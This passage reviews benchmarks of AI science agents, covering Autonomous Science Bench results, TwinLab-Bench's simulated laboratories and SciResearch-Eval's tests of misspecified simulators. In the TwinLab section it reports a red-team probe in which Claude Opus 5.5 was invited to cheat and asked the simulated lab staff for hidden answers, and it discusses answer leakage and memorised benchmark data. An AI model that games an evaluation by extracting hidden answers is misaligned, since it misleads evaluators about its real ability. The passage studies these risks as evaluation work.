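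This work exposed several shortcuts. In the nuclease data, the share of active variants ranged from 0.5% to 76% across parts of the original library, so the benchmark hides which part each variant came from. In the coercivity campaign, the published literature points to alloys of about half cobalt and half nickel, and choosing the 64 alloys nearest to that mixture finds 39 of the best 60 without using any results. The data contain two separate peaks, so half of the discovery score now depends on the peak that the agent covered less well. An agent that finds only the well-known peak gets at most 0.25, below the threshold of 0.60.

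The checks did not work perfectly on every campaign:

- Biosensor: the strategy that orders variants with the most catalogued mutations passes both gates on 2 of 30 splits.
- Oxygen evolution: the reference solution breaks ties by the order of the catalogue, and it passes for only 6 of the 12 orders tried. The released version uses one of those six.
- Suzuki: the thresholds work with the chloride results as starting data. With any of three other sets of starting results, a static strategy or a zero-measurement predictor does about as well as the reference solution.
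- Coercivity: the discovery gate requires 60% of a perfect score, breaking the limit of one half, because the best static rule scores exactly 50%.

The oxygen-evolution problem is the least serious, since three agents passed that campaign in every trial. The biosensor problem may matter more than 2 splits in 30 suggests. In the seven trials that passed, about 70% of the first batch were hits, compared with 9% for random selection, even though the agents had no measurements yet from the parts of the protein they could change. They may have known enough biology to choose well, but they may also have noticed which mutations the original researchers kept combining in the listed experiments, which hints at what worked.

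The thresholds also have little meaning outside the benchmark. The agent needs 32 standouts because the Suzuki reference solution finds 38. A pass shows that the agent came close to or beat one reference solution, but a real project might need more or fewer standouts.

### Results by gate

All 180 of Wen and Liu's trials completed every round and delivered a valid program, so no failure was due to the agent stopping early. The table shows how many of the 18 trials (three per campaign) passed each gate for each of the ten configurations.

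| Model | Both gates | Discovery | Learning | Cost of 18 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 13 (72%) | 15 | 15 | $190 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 12 (67%) | 13 | 16 | $173 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8 (44%) | 11 | 11 | $52 |
| Muse Wonder | 7 (39%) | 9 | 9 | $45 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 5 (28%) | 11 | 6 | $7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2 (11%) | 5 | 11 | $8 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 2 (11%) | 7 | 9 | $26 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 1 (6%) | 7 | 2 | $22 |
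| MiniMax M3 | 1 (6%) | 6 | 1 | $28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | $8 |

Luna and Sonnet 5.5 cost about the same, but Luna is better at finding good designs and Sonnet is better at predicting them. In one nuclease trial, Sonnet found 195 active variants, more than the 190 required, but many were near-copies of each other. The 195 variants came from only 142 families, and the gate requires 175.

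Luna is also the cheapest per success, at $1.38 compared with $14.63 for Astra. But it would be poor value in a real laboratory, because failed campaigns also use up material and Luna needs 3.6 campaigns for each success, compared with 1.4 for Astra.

The campaigns differ in which gate causes trouble.

| Campaign | Passed, of 30 | Failed discovery only | Failed learning only | Failed both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
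| Oxygen evolution | 13 | 0 | 13 | 4 |
| Suzuki | 12 | 5 | 2 | 11 |
| Nuclease | 8 | 5 | 0 | 17 |
| Biosensor | 7 | 14 | 0 | 9 |
| Propylene | 6 | 1 | 19 | 4 |
| Coercivity | 5 | 4 | 0 | 21 |

On oxygen evolution, most agents found enough good oxides, but their models often failed on the four-metal oxides they could not order. Coercivity was the hardest campaign. The instructions don't give the number of peaks, and in 9 of the 30 trials the agent never reached the second one. The campaign is also harder because Wen and Liu raised its discovery threshold to exclude a static rule.

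Many failures were close. On the biosensor campaign, which requires 21 hits, Astra found 21, 19 and 21 in its three trials and passed twice, while Opus 5.5 found 16, 19 and 17 and never passed. In one Suzuki trial, Opus 5.5 failed because it found 30 of the required 32 standouts, although its model scored 57% above the learning threshold. The scores for each gate are therefore more informative than the success rates, particularly with only three trials per campaign.

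### What the models may already know

All six campaigns use published data, and a model may have learned some of it in training. The agents could also search the web, though the benchmark blocks known sources of the answers. The zero-measurement predictors failed, but they are simple rules and regressions, so their failure doesn't show that a language model would fail without experiments.

Models may already know some of the published results used to test them. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), a similar test of language models on published experiments, dropped a perovskite dataset from its main results because the models showed strong signs of having memorised it. It also reports that the models seemed to know the Suzuki reaction well. *Pre-trained knowledge elevates large language models beyond traditional chemical reaction optimizers* (2025)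 replayed two published Suzuki datasets and credits the models' advantage to what they already knew. An agent can legitimately use general knowledge of which ligands usually work, but it shouldn't be recalling the yields in Pfizer's table. An evaluator could estimate the effect of prior knowledge by giving each agent a budget of zero experiments and scoring its program.

Unpublished records avoid most of this problem. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tests agents on 20 decisions from real laboratory records that are unlikely to be online. The agent sees the records up to a certain point and has to commit to the next step. GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 40.8% of the criteria. Reilly and colleagues report that agents interpret earlier experiments well but rarely choose the right next one, which resembles Sonnet's weakness on Autonomous Science Bench. However, the criteria come from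 what the laboratory decided, so an agent with a different but equally good plan could lose marks, as on ResearchClawBench.

### What a replay leaves out

The Suzuki campaign is a replay, so the agent can't try a ligand beyond the eleven in the record, even with good reason. The next benchmark, from Wan and Zhu, also handles requests outside the record.

The agent also can't repeat a measurement, because the rules forbid ordering the same design twice. A chemist would normally rerun a reaction that gave a surprising yield. Franklin and colleagues removed 268 of Pfizer's 5,760 records for inconsistencies or visible errors, but the campaign apparently still includes them, since its starting data, pool and held-out set add up to exactly 5,760. An agent that receives a faulty record can only check it by comparing it with similar reactions.

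A replay also leaves out the problems that interrupt physical experiments. *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026) describes the A-Lab in Berkeley, where robots make and test new materials overnight. When a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out, the work stops and a graduate student gets an alert. Measurements can also be hard to interpret, but in a replay someone has already decided what each one means. The A-Lab's researchers had to correct a 2023 paper after outsiders questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims.

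When results are immediate, an agent also doesn't have to decide what to do while waiting. *SlowLab* (Ding and Feng, 2026) tests this decision with simulated greenhouses. An agent has four compartments for one year, and each crop takes 180 days. It can stop a crop early only by destroying it, and at the end it recommends settings for future crops. Three low-cost language models recommended settings worth €28.0 to €29.6 per square metre, about the same as a grower's standard settings, which earned €29.3 without any experiments. A numerical optimiser reached €33.6, but it had the advantage of starting from the standard settings. The language models planted all four compartments at about the same time, waited for the harvest and planted again, so readings from growing crops never affected what they planted. This may have made little difference, because access to those readings didn't improve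 the optimiser's results.

### The plan for a live laboratory

Wen and Liu plan to connect the same software to a real laboratory, which would provide unpublished results. They have designed but not yet tested a scheduler that would divide the laboratory's limited measurements among the agents before each round.

Suppose five agents each request 48 measurements in a round and the laboratory can make 120. The scheduler estimates each agent's chance of success, starting from that agent's replay results but giving them little weight. If two agents' estimates are above a set threshold, each of those agents gets its full 48. The scheduler then assigns the remaining 24 one at a time, each to the agent whose next measurement would most improve the choice of the best agent. After the round, it updates its estimates and divides the next 120.

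The scheduler would predict how agents with reduced budgets would have done with full ones, using a model trained on pairs of replay runs. In each pair, the same agent attempts a campaign once with a reduced budget and once with a full one. This assumes that reduced-budget and full-budget results are related in the same way in a live laboratory as in replay. Wen and Liu intend to report these predictions alongside the observed passes and failures.

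Setting the thresholds may be harder than dividing the measurements. In a replay, Wen and Liu can try dozens of strategies on the complete data before any agent starts, and they know how many good designs there are. In a live campaign on untested designs, nobody would know whether finding 32 standouts was possible or whether a static strategy could do it. The laboratory would also have to measure enough held-out designs for the learning gate. The Suzuki campaign has 1,844 held-out designs, almost ten times as many as one agent can order.

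## TwinLab-Bench: agents design experiments in simulated copies of real laboratories

Scientists often need an experiment that is not on Autonomous Science Bench's fixed lists, such as a new control for a puzzling result. To test whether agents can design such experiments, an evaluator has to return a believable result for each experiment they propose, without using a laboratory.

One way is to invent the science as well. *An AI Scientist Benchmark* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) puts agents in five virtual worlds, each with about five laws unlike Earth's. A program computes the result of each experiment, and the agents can't have read the answers anywhere. GPT-5.5 found all five laws of the chemistry world, but neither it nor Gemini 3.5 Flash found more than three in the physics, ecology or genetics worlds. The drawback is that real scientific knowledge is little help in these worlds and may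 mislead agents, while a working chemist uses it all the time.

Interpolating between recorded measurements stays closer to real experiments. *Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments* (Cai, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses recorded data to build virtual instruments for 37 tasks in condensed-matter physics. If a laboratory measured a voltage at 1 and 2 kelvin, the virtual instrument can estimate the voltage at 1.5 kelvin. This works for settings that vary smoothly, but not for a new kind of sample.

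A language model will answer any request, but it may make up the numbers. In *EnvSimBench*, Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) gave models the state of a software environment, a command and the command's code, and asked for the new state. DeepSeek-V3.2 was always right when the command changed nothing, right 22% of the time when it changed one or two things, and right 4% of the time when it changed seven or more. The models could probably do better with extended reasoning, which the test didn't allow, but a model simulating a laboratory wouldn't have code that predicts the results.

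Wan and Zhu released TwinLab-Bench in November 2026. Each of its 52 tasks has a *twin*, a simulated copy of one real laboratory. The tested agent describes any experiment it likes in plain language, and a second agent, which uses a language model, responds as the laboratory would. The second agent is supposed to take its numbers from the laboratory's records, or from programs fitted to them, instead of making them up.

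### Who knows the answer

For each task, Wan and Zhu picked a cutoff, a point in a real laboratory's work. The tested agent gets the notebooks, raw data and provisional conclusions that the laboratory had by then. The *hidden truth* is what the laboratory or later researchers found after the cutoff. A third agent, the judge, compares the tested agent's final report with the hidden truth.

| | Tested agent | TwinLab agent (the laboratory) | Judge |
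|---|---|---|---|
| Material from before the cutoff | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Full record and hidden truth | No | Yes | Yes |
| Rubric conditions for full credit | No | Yes | Yes |
| The tested agent's commands and web searches | Yes | No | Yes |
| How the laboratory produced each reading | No | Yes | Yes |

In 37 tasks, the agent has to decide which of the laboratory's conclusions hold. In five, it has to find the cause of a failure, and in ten, it has to give a procedure that achieves some research goal. All but three tasks come directly from one laboratory's records, and the other three combine real data with a problem documented elsewhere.

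When a request arrives, the TwinLab agent first looks for a comparable experiment in the record. If it finds one, it returns the recorded value. Otherwise it runs a *calculator*, a program that Wan and Zhu wrote for that task, for example by fitting a physical model to the laboratory's measurements. It then writes the result in the format of the real instrument. Results from separate samples vary randomly by as much as they do in the real laboratory. Once the agent being tested has used up a sample, it cannot use that sample again.

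Calculators cover only settings near the recorded ones, and each extension beyond the recorded settings needs a written justification, such as a relationship from the literature. If neither the record nor the literature constrains the answer, the TwinLab agent charges nothing and tells the tested agent that the simulation does not cover the experiment.

### The phonon-burst task

Some dark matter detectors are small silicon crystals, cooled to near absolute zero, with aluminium sensors on the surface. The sensors pick up phonons, the vibrations that carry heat through a crystal. These detectors register far more small bursts of phonons than background radiation can explain. In *Aluminum Relaxation as the Source of Excess Low Energy Events* (2024), the physicist Roger Romani proposed that stress in the aluminium films was causing the excess.

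In the TwinLab-Bench task, the agent chooses devices and measurements from a menu to test the research group's existing explanation, that the bursts come from the film. The correct answer, hidden from the agent, comes from a later experiment. *Spontaneous generation of athermal phonon bursts within bulk silicon causing excess noise* (Chang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) compared two detectors with identical sensors, one with a crystal 1 mm thick and the other 4 mm. If the bursts came from the film, the two detectors should have been about equally noisy. But the noise shared by a detector's two sensors was four times as large in the thicker detector, so most of the bursts come from the silicon. Romani co-wrote the paper.

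An agent could order the right detectors and still get the wrong answer, because the bursts become less frequent after cooling. Chang and colleagues found that the burst rate falls with time as t^−0.635, so the rate on day 12 is about 32% of the rate on day 2. If the agent measured the thin detector on day 2 and the thick one on day 12, it would find a thick-to-thin ratio of 4 × 0.32, or about 1.3, and might conclude that thickness hardly matters.

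The report also has to avoid ruling out the aluminium film entirely, because the film is a minor source of events. Some events appear in only one of a detector's two sensors, and *Low Energy Backgrounds and Excess Noise in a Two-Channel Low-Threshold Calorimeter* (2024) traces these to the aluminium.

Suppose the agent asked for a 2 mm crystal, which the group had never made. A calculator fitted to the other two would return about twice the noise of the 1 mm detector, with some scatter. The estimate is sensible, but it assumes that noise grows with thickness, which is what the agent is trying to find out.

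### How close the readings are to real ones

A simulated environment has high fidelity if it behaves like the system it represents. According to *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), some developers test this by asking a language model to tell the real environment from the synthetic one, which mainly measures whether the simulation looks plausible. Wan and Zhu instead compared numbers from the simulated laboratory with those from the real one.

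TwinLab-Bench took the experiments from the expert routes of 12 tasks and requested each experiment in two separate sessions. An expert route is a sequence of experiments in the record that leads to the hidden truth. DeepSeek-flash simulated the laboratory in three setups.

| Setup | Answers that depart from the record | Requests with inconsistent answers |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with the task description | 41% | 31% |
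| Language model with the raw materials too | 14% | 8% |
| Full TwinLab agent | 2% | 4% |

The model with the raw materials could still copy the wrong number, so access to the record isn't enough. The 2% error rate comes from three wrong answers out of 126, all in one task. These requests were also the easiest kind, because the right value was in the files each time.

Experiments outside the record usually have no real reading to compare with the calculators' results, so Wan and Zhu tested the calculators by hiding 15 recorded readings from three tasks and having a separate session rebuild them without those readings. The median error was 0.74% for conditions between recorded ones and 2.47% for conditions beyond them. These errors are small, but a third of the predictions missed by more than twice the laboratory's measured repeatability, so the calculators add some error of their own. The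 three tasks also suit the method, because in each a measurement changes along a continuous scale.

Most readings don't need much extrapolation. Over 831 runs, the TwinLab agent looked up 53% of its readings in the record and got another 23% from calculators calibrated on the same laboratory's data, so 76% rest on real measurements. The record contains the conditions of 78% of the experiments that decide a task, and only 7% of these experiments lie entirely outside it.

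To see how much the rest matters, Wan and Zhu replaced the extrapolations in six tasks with plausible alternatives. This changed between 12% and 44% of the calculators' outputs. Three agents then attempted the altered tasks. The verdict changed in two of the 12 cases with a comparable earlier run, and the median change in score across the 12 was zero.

This is only limited reassurance, because on some tasks the alteration could hardly have affected the conclusions. On a task about fruit flies, for example, no agent requested the altered experiment. The phonon task is a better test, because 39% of the outputs changed and the judge had cited affected readings as evidence in 20 of 21 earlier runs. All three agents still reached the same conclusions on that task. But on a task about cleaning bones for radiocarbon dating, the correct conclusion depends on the size of an extrapolated residue, and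 one agent changed a recommendation.

### Zero for a wrong answer

The judge uses a rubric, as in PaperBench. Some items are about whether the report's conclusion is right, and others are about whether the agent's own experiments support it. A few are *core items*, and if any of these gets less than full credit, the run scores zero.

The rule is harsh but easy to defend. If a report identifies the wrong step of a procedure as the faulty one, a laboratory that follows it will fix the wrong step, however good the rest of the report is.

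It also makes the scores close to all-or-nothing. Claude Opus 5.5's average of 40.2 is about what an agent would get by scoring 95 on 22 tasks and zero on the other 30, so it is better read as a rough share of tasks solved than as typical progress on each task. When Wan and Zhu repeated two of the model's failed runs with twice the budget, the scores rose from 0 to 95 and 96.4.

When a core item receives full credit, the judge checks it twice more, and either check can reduce the item to zero. The extra checks can therefore only lower a score. If a single check wrongly rejected 5% of sound items, three independent checks would wrongly reject about 14%.

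Replaying the expert routes gave an average score of 97.8. This shows that the tasks can be solved in the twins, but it isn't a human baseline, because someone following an expert route already knows which experiments worked and makes no decisions. Wan and Zhu also set most budgets at one to three times what the expert route uses. A human baseline would require scientists who don't know the outcome to work from the same files with the same budget. Some of them would probably score zero on the phonon task, since specialists had taken the film explanation seriously.

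### Results for 13 models

The table shows seven of the 13 models, all at high reasoning effort. The cost is for all 52 tasks. Simulating the laboratory and judging the reports added only about $55.

| Model | All tasks | Physical sciences | Life sciences | Engineering | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 45.0 | 34.0 | 48.0 | 58.3 | $424 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 40.2 | 31.6 | 44.5 | 47.6 | $141 |
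| GPT-6.1 Sol | 31.7 | 28.5 | 29.2 | 41.3 | $46 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30.7 | 32.0 | 33.2 | 24.2 | $309 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 28.7 | 27.1 | 18.9 | 47.6 | $60 |
| DeepSeek-flash | 20.0 | 14.0 | 24.1 | 23.3 | $12 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 10.6 | 3.0 | 14.9 | 16.1 | $3 |

Most models attempted each task once. Fable's lead over Opus is only two or three tasks and could easily be luck. DeepSeek-flash ran the whole benchmark three times, and its average score per run ranged from 15.9 to 21.9, so differences of a few points mean little. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be chance.

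Astra narrowly led Opus on Autonomous Science Bench but is well behind it on TwinLab-Bench. Choosing from a catalogue and designing an experiment may be partly different skills, though the two benchmarks also differ in subject and scoring.

### Explanations accepted without a test

Opus scored zero in 16 runs on the tasks that need experiments. In seven of those runs, it accepted an explanation without running an experiment that could have ruled out the alternatives. In four, it chose a procedure based on weak early evidence, and in one it used up a scarce material too soon. In the other four, it misread its results or reported them wrongly.

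In one of these tasks, a test for glycogen, a stored sugar, in oyster tissue gave readings about 30% too low. Opus checked the pipettes with water, ruled them out and blamed the calibration. The real cause was a step meant to transfer one microlitre of sample, which delivered only about 70% of that volume. Opus could have diluted the sample and transferred a larger volume. If the reading had then recovered, Opus would have known the transfer was at fault. If it had stayed low, the calibration would have remained a possible cause.

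Opus rarely failed for lack of budget. It spent at least 90% of the budget in only eight of its 21 failed runs on tasks with paid experiments, and doubling the budget for those eight made two of them succeed. Opus seems to have stopped because it judged its explanation good enough.

Reilly and colleagues found the same weakness in decisions from real laboratory records. In one task, a compound that kills cells also sets off a strong early signal, and the records don't show whether the signal causes the deaths. Four of the five agents designed the experiment that would settle this, but ranked it second. When a one-sentence hint told GPT-6 Astra to rank first the experiment that separates a cause from a bystander, its score rose from 4 to 15 out of 20. Similar hints corrected its main decision in all four other tasks where Reilly and colleagues tried them. So the models have the necessary knowledge,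 but they needed the hint to know when to use it, which is a large part of being a good experimentalist.

Other failures came after the agent had planned the right experiment. Opus wrote a plan before each run, and Wan and Zhu found 11 decisions that it stated in full in the plan but on which it still lost marks. In nine of these cases, Opus ran the experiment as planned and then drew the wrong conclusion or misreported the result. An evaluator who graded only the plans would have missed these errors. In one run, Opus regrew a patient's cell line twice to check for a defect, got two low results and still called the line normal.

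Cai and colleagues saw a similar pattern in older models. Their agents met 70–83% of the criteria for taking measurements but only 28–46% of those for analysing them. When the agents received clean data and had no measurements to take, their analysis scores rose by 26 percentage points on average. Much of the problem therefore seems to come from doing both jobs in one long session.

### A laboratory that has read the answer

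The most serious doubt about TwinLab-Bench is that the language model simulating the laboratory has access to both the hidden truth and the rubric. It might reveal the answer, or choose readings that make the answer look clearer than it was. Wan and Zhu reply that the model needs the hidden truth because its readings must be consistent with a cause the real laboratory discovered only later.

TwinLab-Bench restricts what the TwinLab agent can do with this knowledge. The agent's tools can only read files, search text and run calculators. If the tested agent asks whether a particular cause is correct, the TwinLab agent has to reply that answering the question requires an experiment. A script reruns every calculator command to check the numbers, and the judge declares a run invalid if a reading leaks the answer or contradicts an earlier one in a way that matters. About 5% of runs were invalid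 and had to be repeated.

An audit of 7,808 replies found one that revealed a hidden mechanism unprompted, in a run that scored zero anyway. But most replies were checked only by a script that searched for suspicious words, which could have missed a subtle hint that used none of them. DeepSeek-flash, the model that had played the laboratory, then examined only 341 replies, including 100 chosen at random. It flagged none of the 100, but that result is consistent with leaks in up to about 3% of the replies it never examined, or more than 200.

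Distorted numbers are a smaller worry, because 99.5% of the readings trace back to the record, a calculator's output or one step of arithmetic. The TwinLab agent still has to judge which recorded sample is comparable to the requested one, and this is harder to check.

Wan and Zhu also invited Opus to cheat on four tasks. All nine attempts failed, but seven were mild attacks in which Opus asked the laboratory's staff for the answer or for other information it wasn't supposed to have. When they asked Opus to look for flaws in the simulation instead, it listed 39, of which 13 were real, all minor. On one task, every reading it called physically implausible was a real measurement. This is a good reason not to judge a simulated laboratory by how realistic it looks to a language model.

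An agent might also know the answer from its training data. Without tools, Opus couldn't recall the source's conclusion for any of the 52 tasks. With a budget of zero, it passed none of the 33 tasks that Wan and Zhu tried, though the rubric partly guaranteed this by requiring evidence from the agent's own experiments. In a stronger test, they changed the true cause in 11 cases and left the agent's starting files unchanged. In one case, the agent never examined the part that had changed. In eight of the other ten, the agent's conclusion matched the new cause.

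That makes memory an unlikely explanation for the scores, but it doesn't rule out leaks. Wan and Zhu changed the TwinLab agent's copy of the hidden truth along with the calculators, so an agent that picked up hints from the laboratory would also have followed the new cause. A more direct test would be to remove the hidden truth and the rubric from the TwinLab agent's files, keep the calculators, and check whether agents still solve as many tasks.

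Even a laboratory agent that never revealed more than it should couldn't return a discovery that nobody has made. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes that a simulation cannot reveal "phenomena absent from the model". If the silicon is not the main source of the phonon bursts, an agent in a real laboratory might find that out, but the twin's calculators are built around the silicon explanation and would keep producing results that support it.

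## SciResearch-Eval: does the agent notice that its simulator is wrong?

Scientists often can't directly measure the quantity they want, so they measure something else, such as a temperature, and infer the quantity by fitting a simulator to the readings. If the simulator leaves out some of the physics, the result can be wrong even when the fit looks excellent. *SciResearch-Eval* (Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora, 2026) tests whether agents notice when this happens and whether they know how far to trust their own results. The three researchers work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and released the benchmark in November.

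Each task concerns a flat plate of unknown material. A heater warms the front, and the back loses heat to the air. The agent must find the plate's conductivity (how easily heat flows through it), its heat capacity (how much heat it stores) and its heat-loss coefficient (how fast the back loses heat). It starts with readings from one experiment and may design four more, choosing the heater's power, the duration and the positions of the thermometers. It also gets a simulator that it can fit to the readings. For each property, it must report a range that it is 95% sure contains the true value.

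The plate is also a simulation, but it is more detailed than the agent's and often includes extra physics. Weston and colleagues therefore know the true properties exactly, and a program can score the answers without a model judge.

### How a good fit gives a wrong answer

In one practice task, the plate has a glued joint in the middle, but the agent's simulator assumes a single solid piece. Glue resists the flow of heat. When heat flows steadily, a plate of thickness L and conductivity k has a resistance of L/k, and the glue adds some further resistance R. The simulator has no R, so it can only explain the extra resistance with a lower conductivity:

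L/k(fitted) = L/k(true) + R

In the practice task, the glue adds 14% to the plate's resistance, so the fitted conductivity comes out 12% too low. The simulated temperatures still follow the readings almost perfectly on a graph. The only clue is in the small differences between them, which form a regular pattern and reach about 25 times the thermometers' noise.

More data of the same kind makes the problem worse by narrowing the uncertainty around a wrong estimate. *Inverting an Imperfect Model* (O'Hagan, 2015) gives the example of a machine that turns effort into work. The model assumes that work is proportional to effort, but the real machine loses more to friction as effort increases. The true rate is 0.65. With 11 measurements at efforts up to 4, the fitted rate is 0.562, with a standard deviation of 0.029. With 91 measurements, it is 0.571, with a standard deviation of 0.012. The estimate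 is only slightly closer to the true rate, but because the standard deviation is smaller, the true rate is now more than six standard deviations away instead of three.

Choosing different measurements does help. With unlimited data, the fitted rate is 0.605 at efforts up to 2, where friction matters less, and 0.529 at efforts from 2 to 6.

### A score that rewards honest uncertainty

The benchmark grades each range with the *interval score*, a standard tool for judging forecasts. Let l and u be the ends of the range and y the true value, all as base-10 logarithms:

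score = (u − l) + 40 × (distance from y to the nearest end, if y is outside the range)

A lower score is better. Because the score uses logarithms, a 10% error counts equally for a poor conductor and a good one. The benchmark averages the score over the three properties.

In another practice task, the true conductivity was 0.70 and Claude Opus 5.5 reported a range of 0.80 to 1.75. The range's width is log(1.75/0.80) = 0.34, and it misses the true value by log(0.80/0.70) = 0.058. The formula multiplies the miss by 40 to get 2.32, then adds the width for a total of 2.66. GPT-6 Astra reported the first range in the table. The second and fourth ranges are invented.

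| Reported range | Width | Miss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.68–0.72 | 0.025 | 0 | 0.025 |
| 0.35–1.40 | 0.602 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.80–1.75 | 0.340 | 0.058 | 2.66 |
| 1.15–1.25 | 0.036 | 0.216 | 8.66 |

An agent gets the best expected score by reporting what it really believes. Suppose it considers raising the upper end of its range by a small amount d. This adds d to the width, but cuts the penalty by 40d if the truth lies above the new upper end. The agent should therefore raise it only if it thinks the chance of that is more than 1 in 40, or 2.5%. The same holds at the lower end, so the best range leaves a 2.5% chance on each side, which is the agent's true 95% range. Statisticians call a score with this property *proper*. Counting how often ranges contain the truth is not proper, because an agent could do well by reporting a range from zero to a billion every time.

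But a proper score can't make an agent suspect something it hasn't thought of. An agent that has never considered glue will honestly report a narrow range around the wrong value.

### Results with and without the right physics

Weston and colleagues ran nine models three times each on 93 held-out tasks, or 2,511 runs in total. In 38 tasks, the simulator leaves out a glued joint, heat radiating from the front, heat escaping through the sides, or the change in conductivity with temperature, and the agent has no correct alternative. In other tasks, the simulator's steps are too coarse, the first readings can't separate the three properties, or the agent has to pick the right simulator from several. About 30% of the tasks are controls with nothing wrong, so an agent that distrusted every simulator would lose points for needlessly wide ranges.

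The current Claude models and Astra did very well when the physics was right. Opus's ranges contained the truth every time in the controls and in the three other kinds of task. The table shows each model's results at its default settings on the 38 tasks with missing physics.

| Model | Ranges containing the truth | Interval score | Runs that named the missing effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99% | 0.020 | 89% |
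| GPT-6 Astra | 94% | 0.037 | 66% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62% | 0.77 | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 56% | 0.75 | 25% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 49% | 1.35 | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39% | 1.39 | 3% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 38% | 1.43 | 14% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 22% | 2.07 | 0% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 20% | 1.76 | 0% |

Astra's 94% is almost exactly what a well-calibrated agent should get. Fable, at 99%, was slightly too cautious, but its ranges were still narrow and it had the best score. The other seven models were wrong far more often than their stated confidence implied.

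Agents also had to predict a reading from an experiment three times as powerful and as long as any they could run. In every run with missing physics, the current Claude models and Astra gave a range that contained the right answer. A fitted simulator can predict temperatures well with the wrong conductivity, because the conductivity error compensates for the missing effect. A benchmark that graded only predictions would have passed Opus, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku on these tasks, although the properties they reported were often wrong.

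### Finding conditions where the simulator works

On the tasks with missing physics, Astra's typical error was about 0.2%, compared with 17% for Opus. Its ranges were also narrower, so it did not succeed by being vague. It got better values because it designed experiments in which the missing physics hardly mattered.

In the task where the true room-temperature conductivity is 0.70, conductivity rises with temperature, but the simulator treats it as constant. Strong heating warms the plate, so the fit returns the conductivity of a hot plate instead of the room-temperature value the agent is supposed to find. Opus ran only experiments with strong heating and gave 1.2 as its best estimate. Astra also ran some with gentle heating and got 0.70. If the conductivity rises in proportion to the warming, halving the heater's power roughly halves the error. But gentle heating also weakens the signal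 relative to the thermometers' noise, so it is a poor choice when the simulator is right.

Other flaws require different experimental designs. When heat could escape through the sides, Astra ran short experiments that ended before much was lost. When the plate had a glued joint, it put thermometers inside the plate and measured the conductivity on either side of the glue. In 96% of runs, it based its final answer on a single experiment that the simulator could fit to nearly the level of the noise. Fable worked similarly. Opus more often combined experiments that no single setting of the simulator could fit, and reported a compromise.

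Astra used only one experiment out of five, but chose it for how well the simulator described the data, which doesn't favour any particular conductivity. This differs from the cherry-picking on InnovationEval, where agents selected training runs for their scores and so kept the luckiest ones.

Even when Opus named the missing effect, its ranges contained the truth in only 77% of cases, compared with 100% for Astra. This differs from its failure on TwinLab-Bench, where it often accepted an explanation without a test that could rule out the others. When Astra didn't name the effect, its ranges still contained the truth in 82% of cases. For example, Astra recognised heat loss through the sides in only one of 33 runs, but 85% of its ranges on those tasks were right.

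Sonnet 5.5 tried the right experiment, gentle heating, in 48 runs, but in 37 of them it still based its answer on data that the simulator didn't fit.

These diagnosis figures are the only ones that needed model judges, and they don't affect the score. Opus 5.5 and Astra read each agent's conclusions with the agent's identity hidden, and agreed 98% of the time on whether the agent had identified the effect. Weston and colleagues had first searched the conclusions for keywords. That method credited Opus with a diagnosis in 59% of runs instead of 35%, because agents often mention a possible cause without settling on it.

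### What hints could and couldn't fix

Weston and colleagues added a one-paragraph hint to the instructions to find out whether the weaker Claude models lacked the ability or just didn't think of the right approach. They tried three versions of the hint on Opus, Sonnet and Haiku 5.5.

One hint was general advice on scientific practice, such as looking for patterns in the misfit. It helped Opus a little and had no detectable effect on the others. Another was a warning that the fit's ranges assume a correct simulator, with an instruction to estimate the simulator's possible error and widen the ranges to match. This changed almost nothing. Opus's ranges contained the truth in 63% of cases with the hint and 62% without it.

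Widening a range by the right amount is hard for an agent that doesn't know what its simulator is missing. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014), in *Learning about Physical Parameters*, studied this problem with the machine from O'Hagan's example. Allowing for an unknown error in the model corrected its predictions within the range of the data, but they recovered the true rate only with realistic assumptions about the error. Weston and colleagues also wrote a simple script that estimates the simulator's error by comparing fits to early and late readings, much as the hint suggests. On practice tasks with both missing physics and coarse steps, the script's ranges contained the true value in only 47% of cases.

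The last hint described Astra's strategy, which was to look for conditions in which the simulator is accurate, check that it fits there, and use only data from those conditions. Scores improved by a factor of 2.5 for Opus, 1.8 for Haiku and 1.6 for Sonnet. But the share of ranges containing the truth rose by only 4 percentage points for Opus and 7 for Haiku, and did not rise for Sonnet. The estimates moved closer to the truth, but the agents also narrowed their ranges, which is why many ranges still missed it.

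The hint worked best where one simple change was enough. Opus improved from 73% to 98% on tasks where conductivity changes with temperature, but stayed at about a third on tasks with heat loss through the sides, even though the hint mentioned shorter experiments. Weston and colleagues had written the hint after seeing how Astra handled the test tasks, so they repeated the experiment on new tasks with a preregistered plan. The improvements were about the same size.

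Hints helped more in the tests by Reilly and colleagues than on SciResearch-Eval, but those tests only required the agent to choose the next step. On SciResearch-Eval, the agent has to turn a hint into an experiment and then get a number from that experiment.

### The price of more reasoning

Developers let users set how much a model reasons before it acts. For the Claude 5.5 models, this setting mattered more than any hint.

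| Model and setting | Ranges containing the truth | Tokens written per run | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, default | 62% | 3,500 | $0.14 |
| Opus 5.5, high | 76% | 5,100 | $0.28 |
| Opus 5.5, extra high | 97% | 47,200 | $1.54 |
| Opus 5.5, maximum | 93% | 75,700 | $2.96 |
| Haiku 5.5, default | 49% | 7,400 | $0.01 |
| Haiku 5.5, maximum | 90% | 95,800 | $0.09 |
| Fable 5.2, low | 80% | 2,800 | $0.24 |
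| Fable 5.2, default | 99% | 20,800 | $1.56 |
| Astra, default | 94% | 3,300 | $1.04 |
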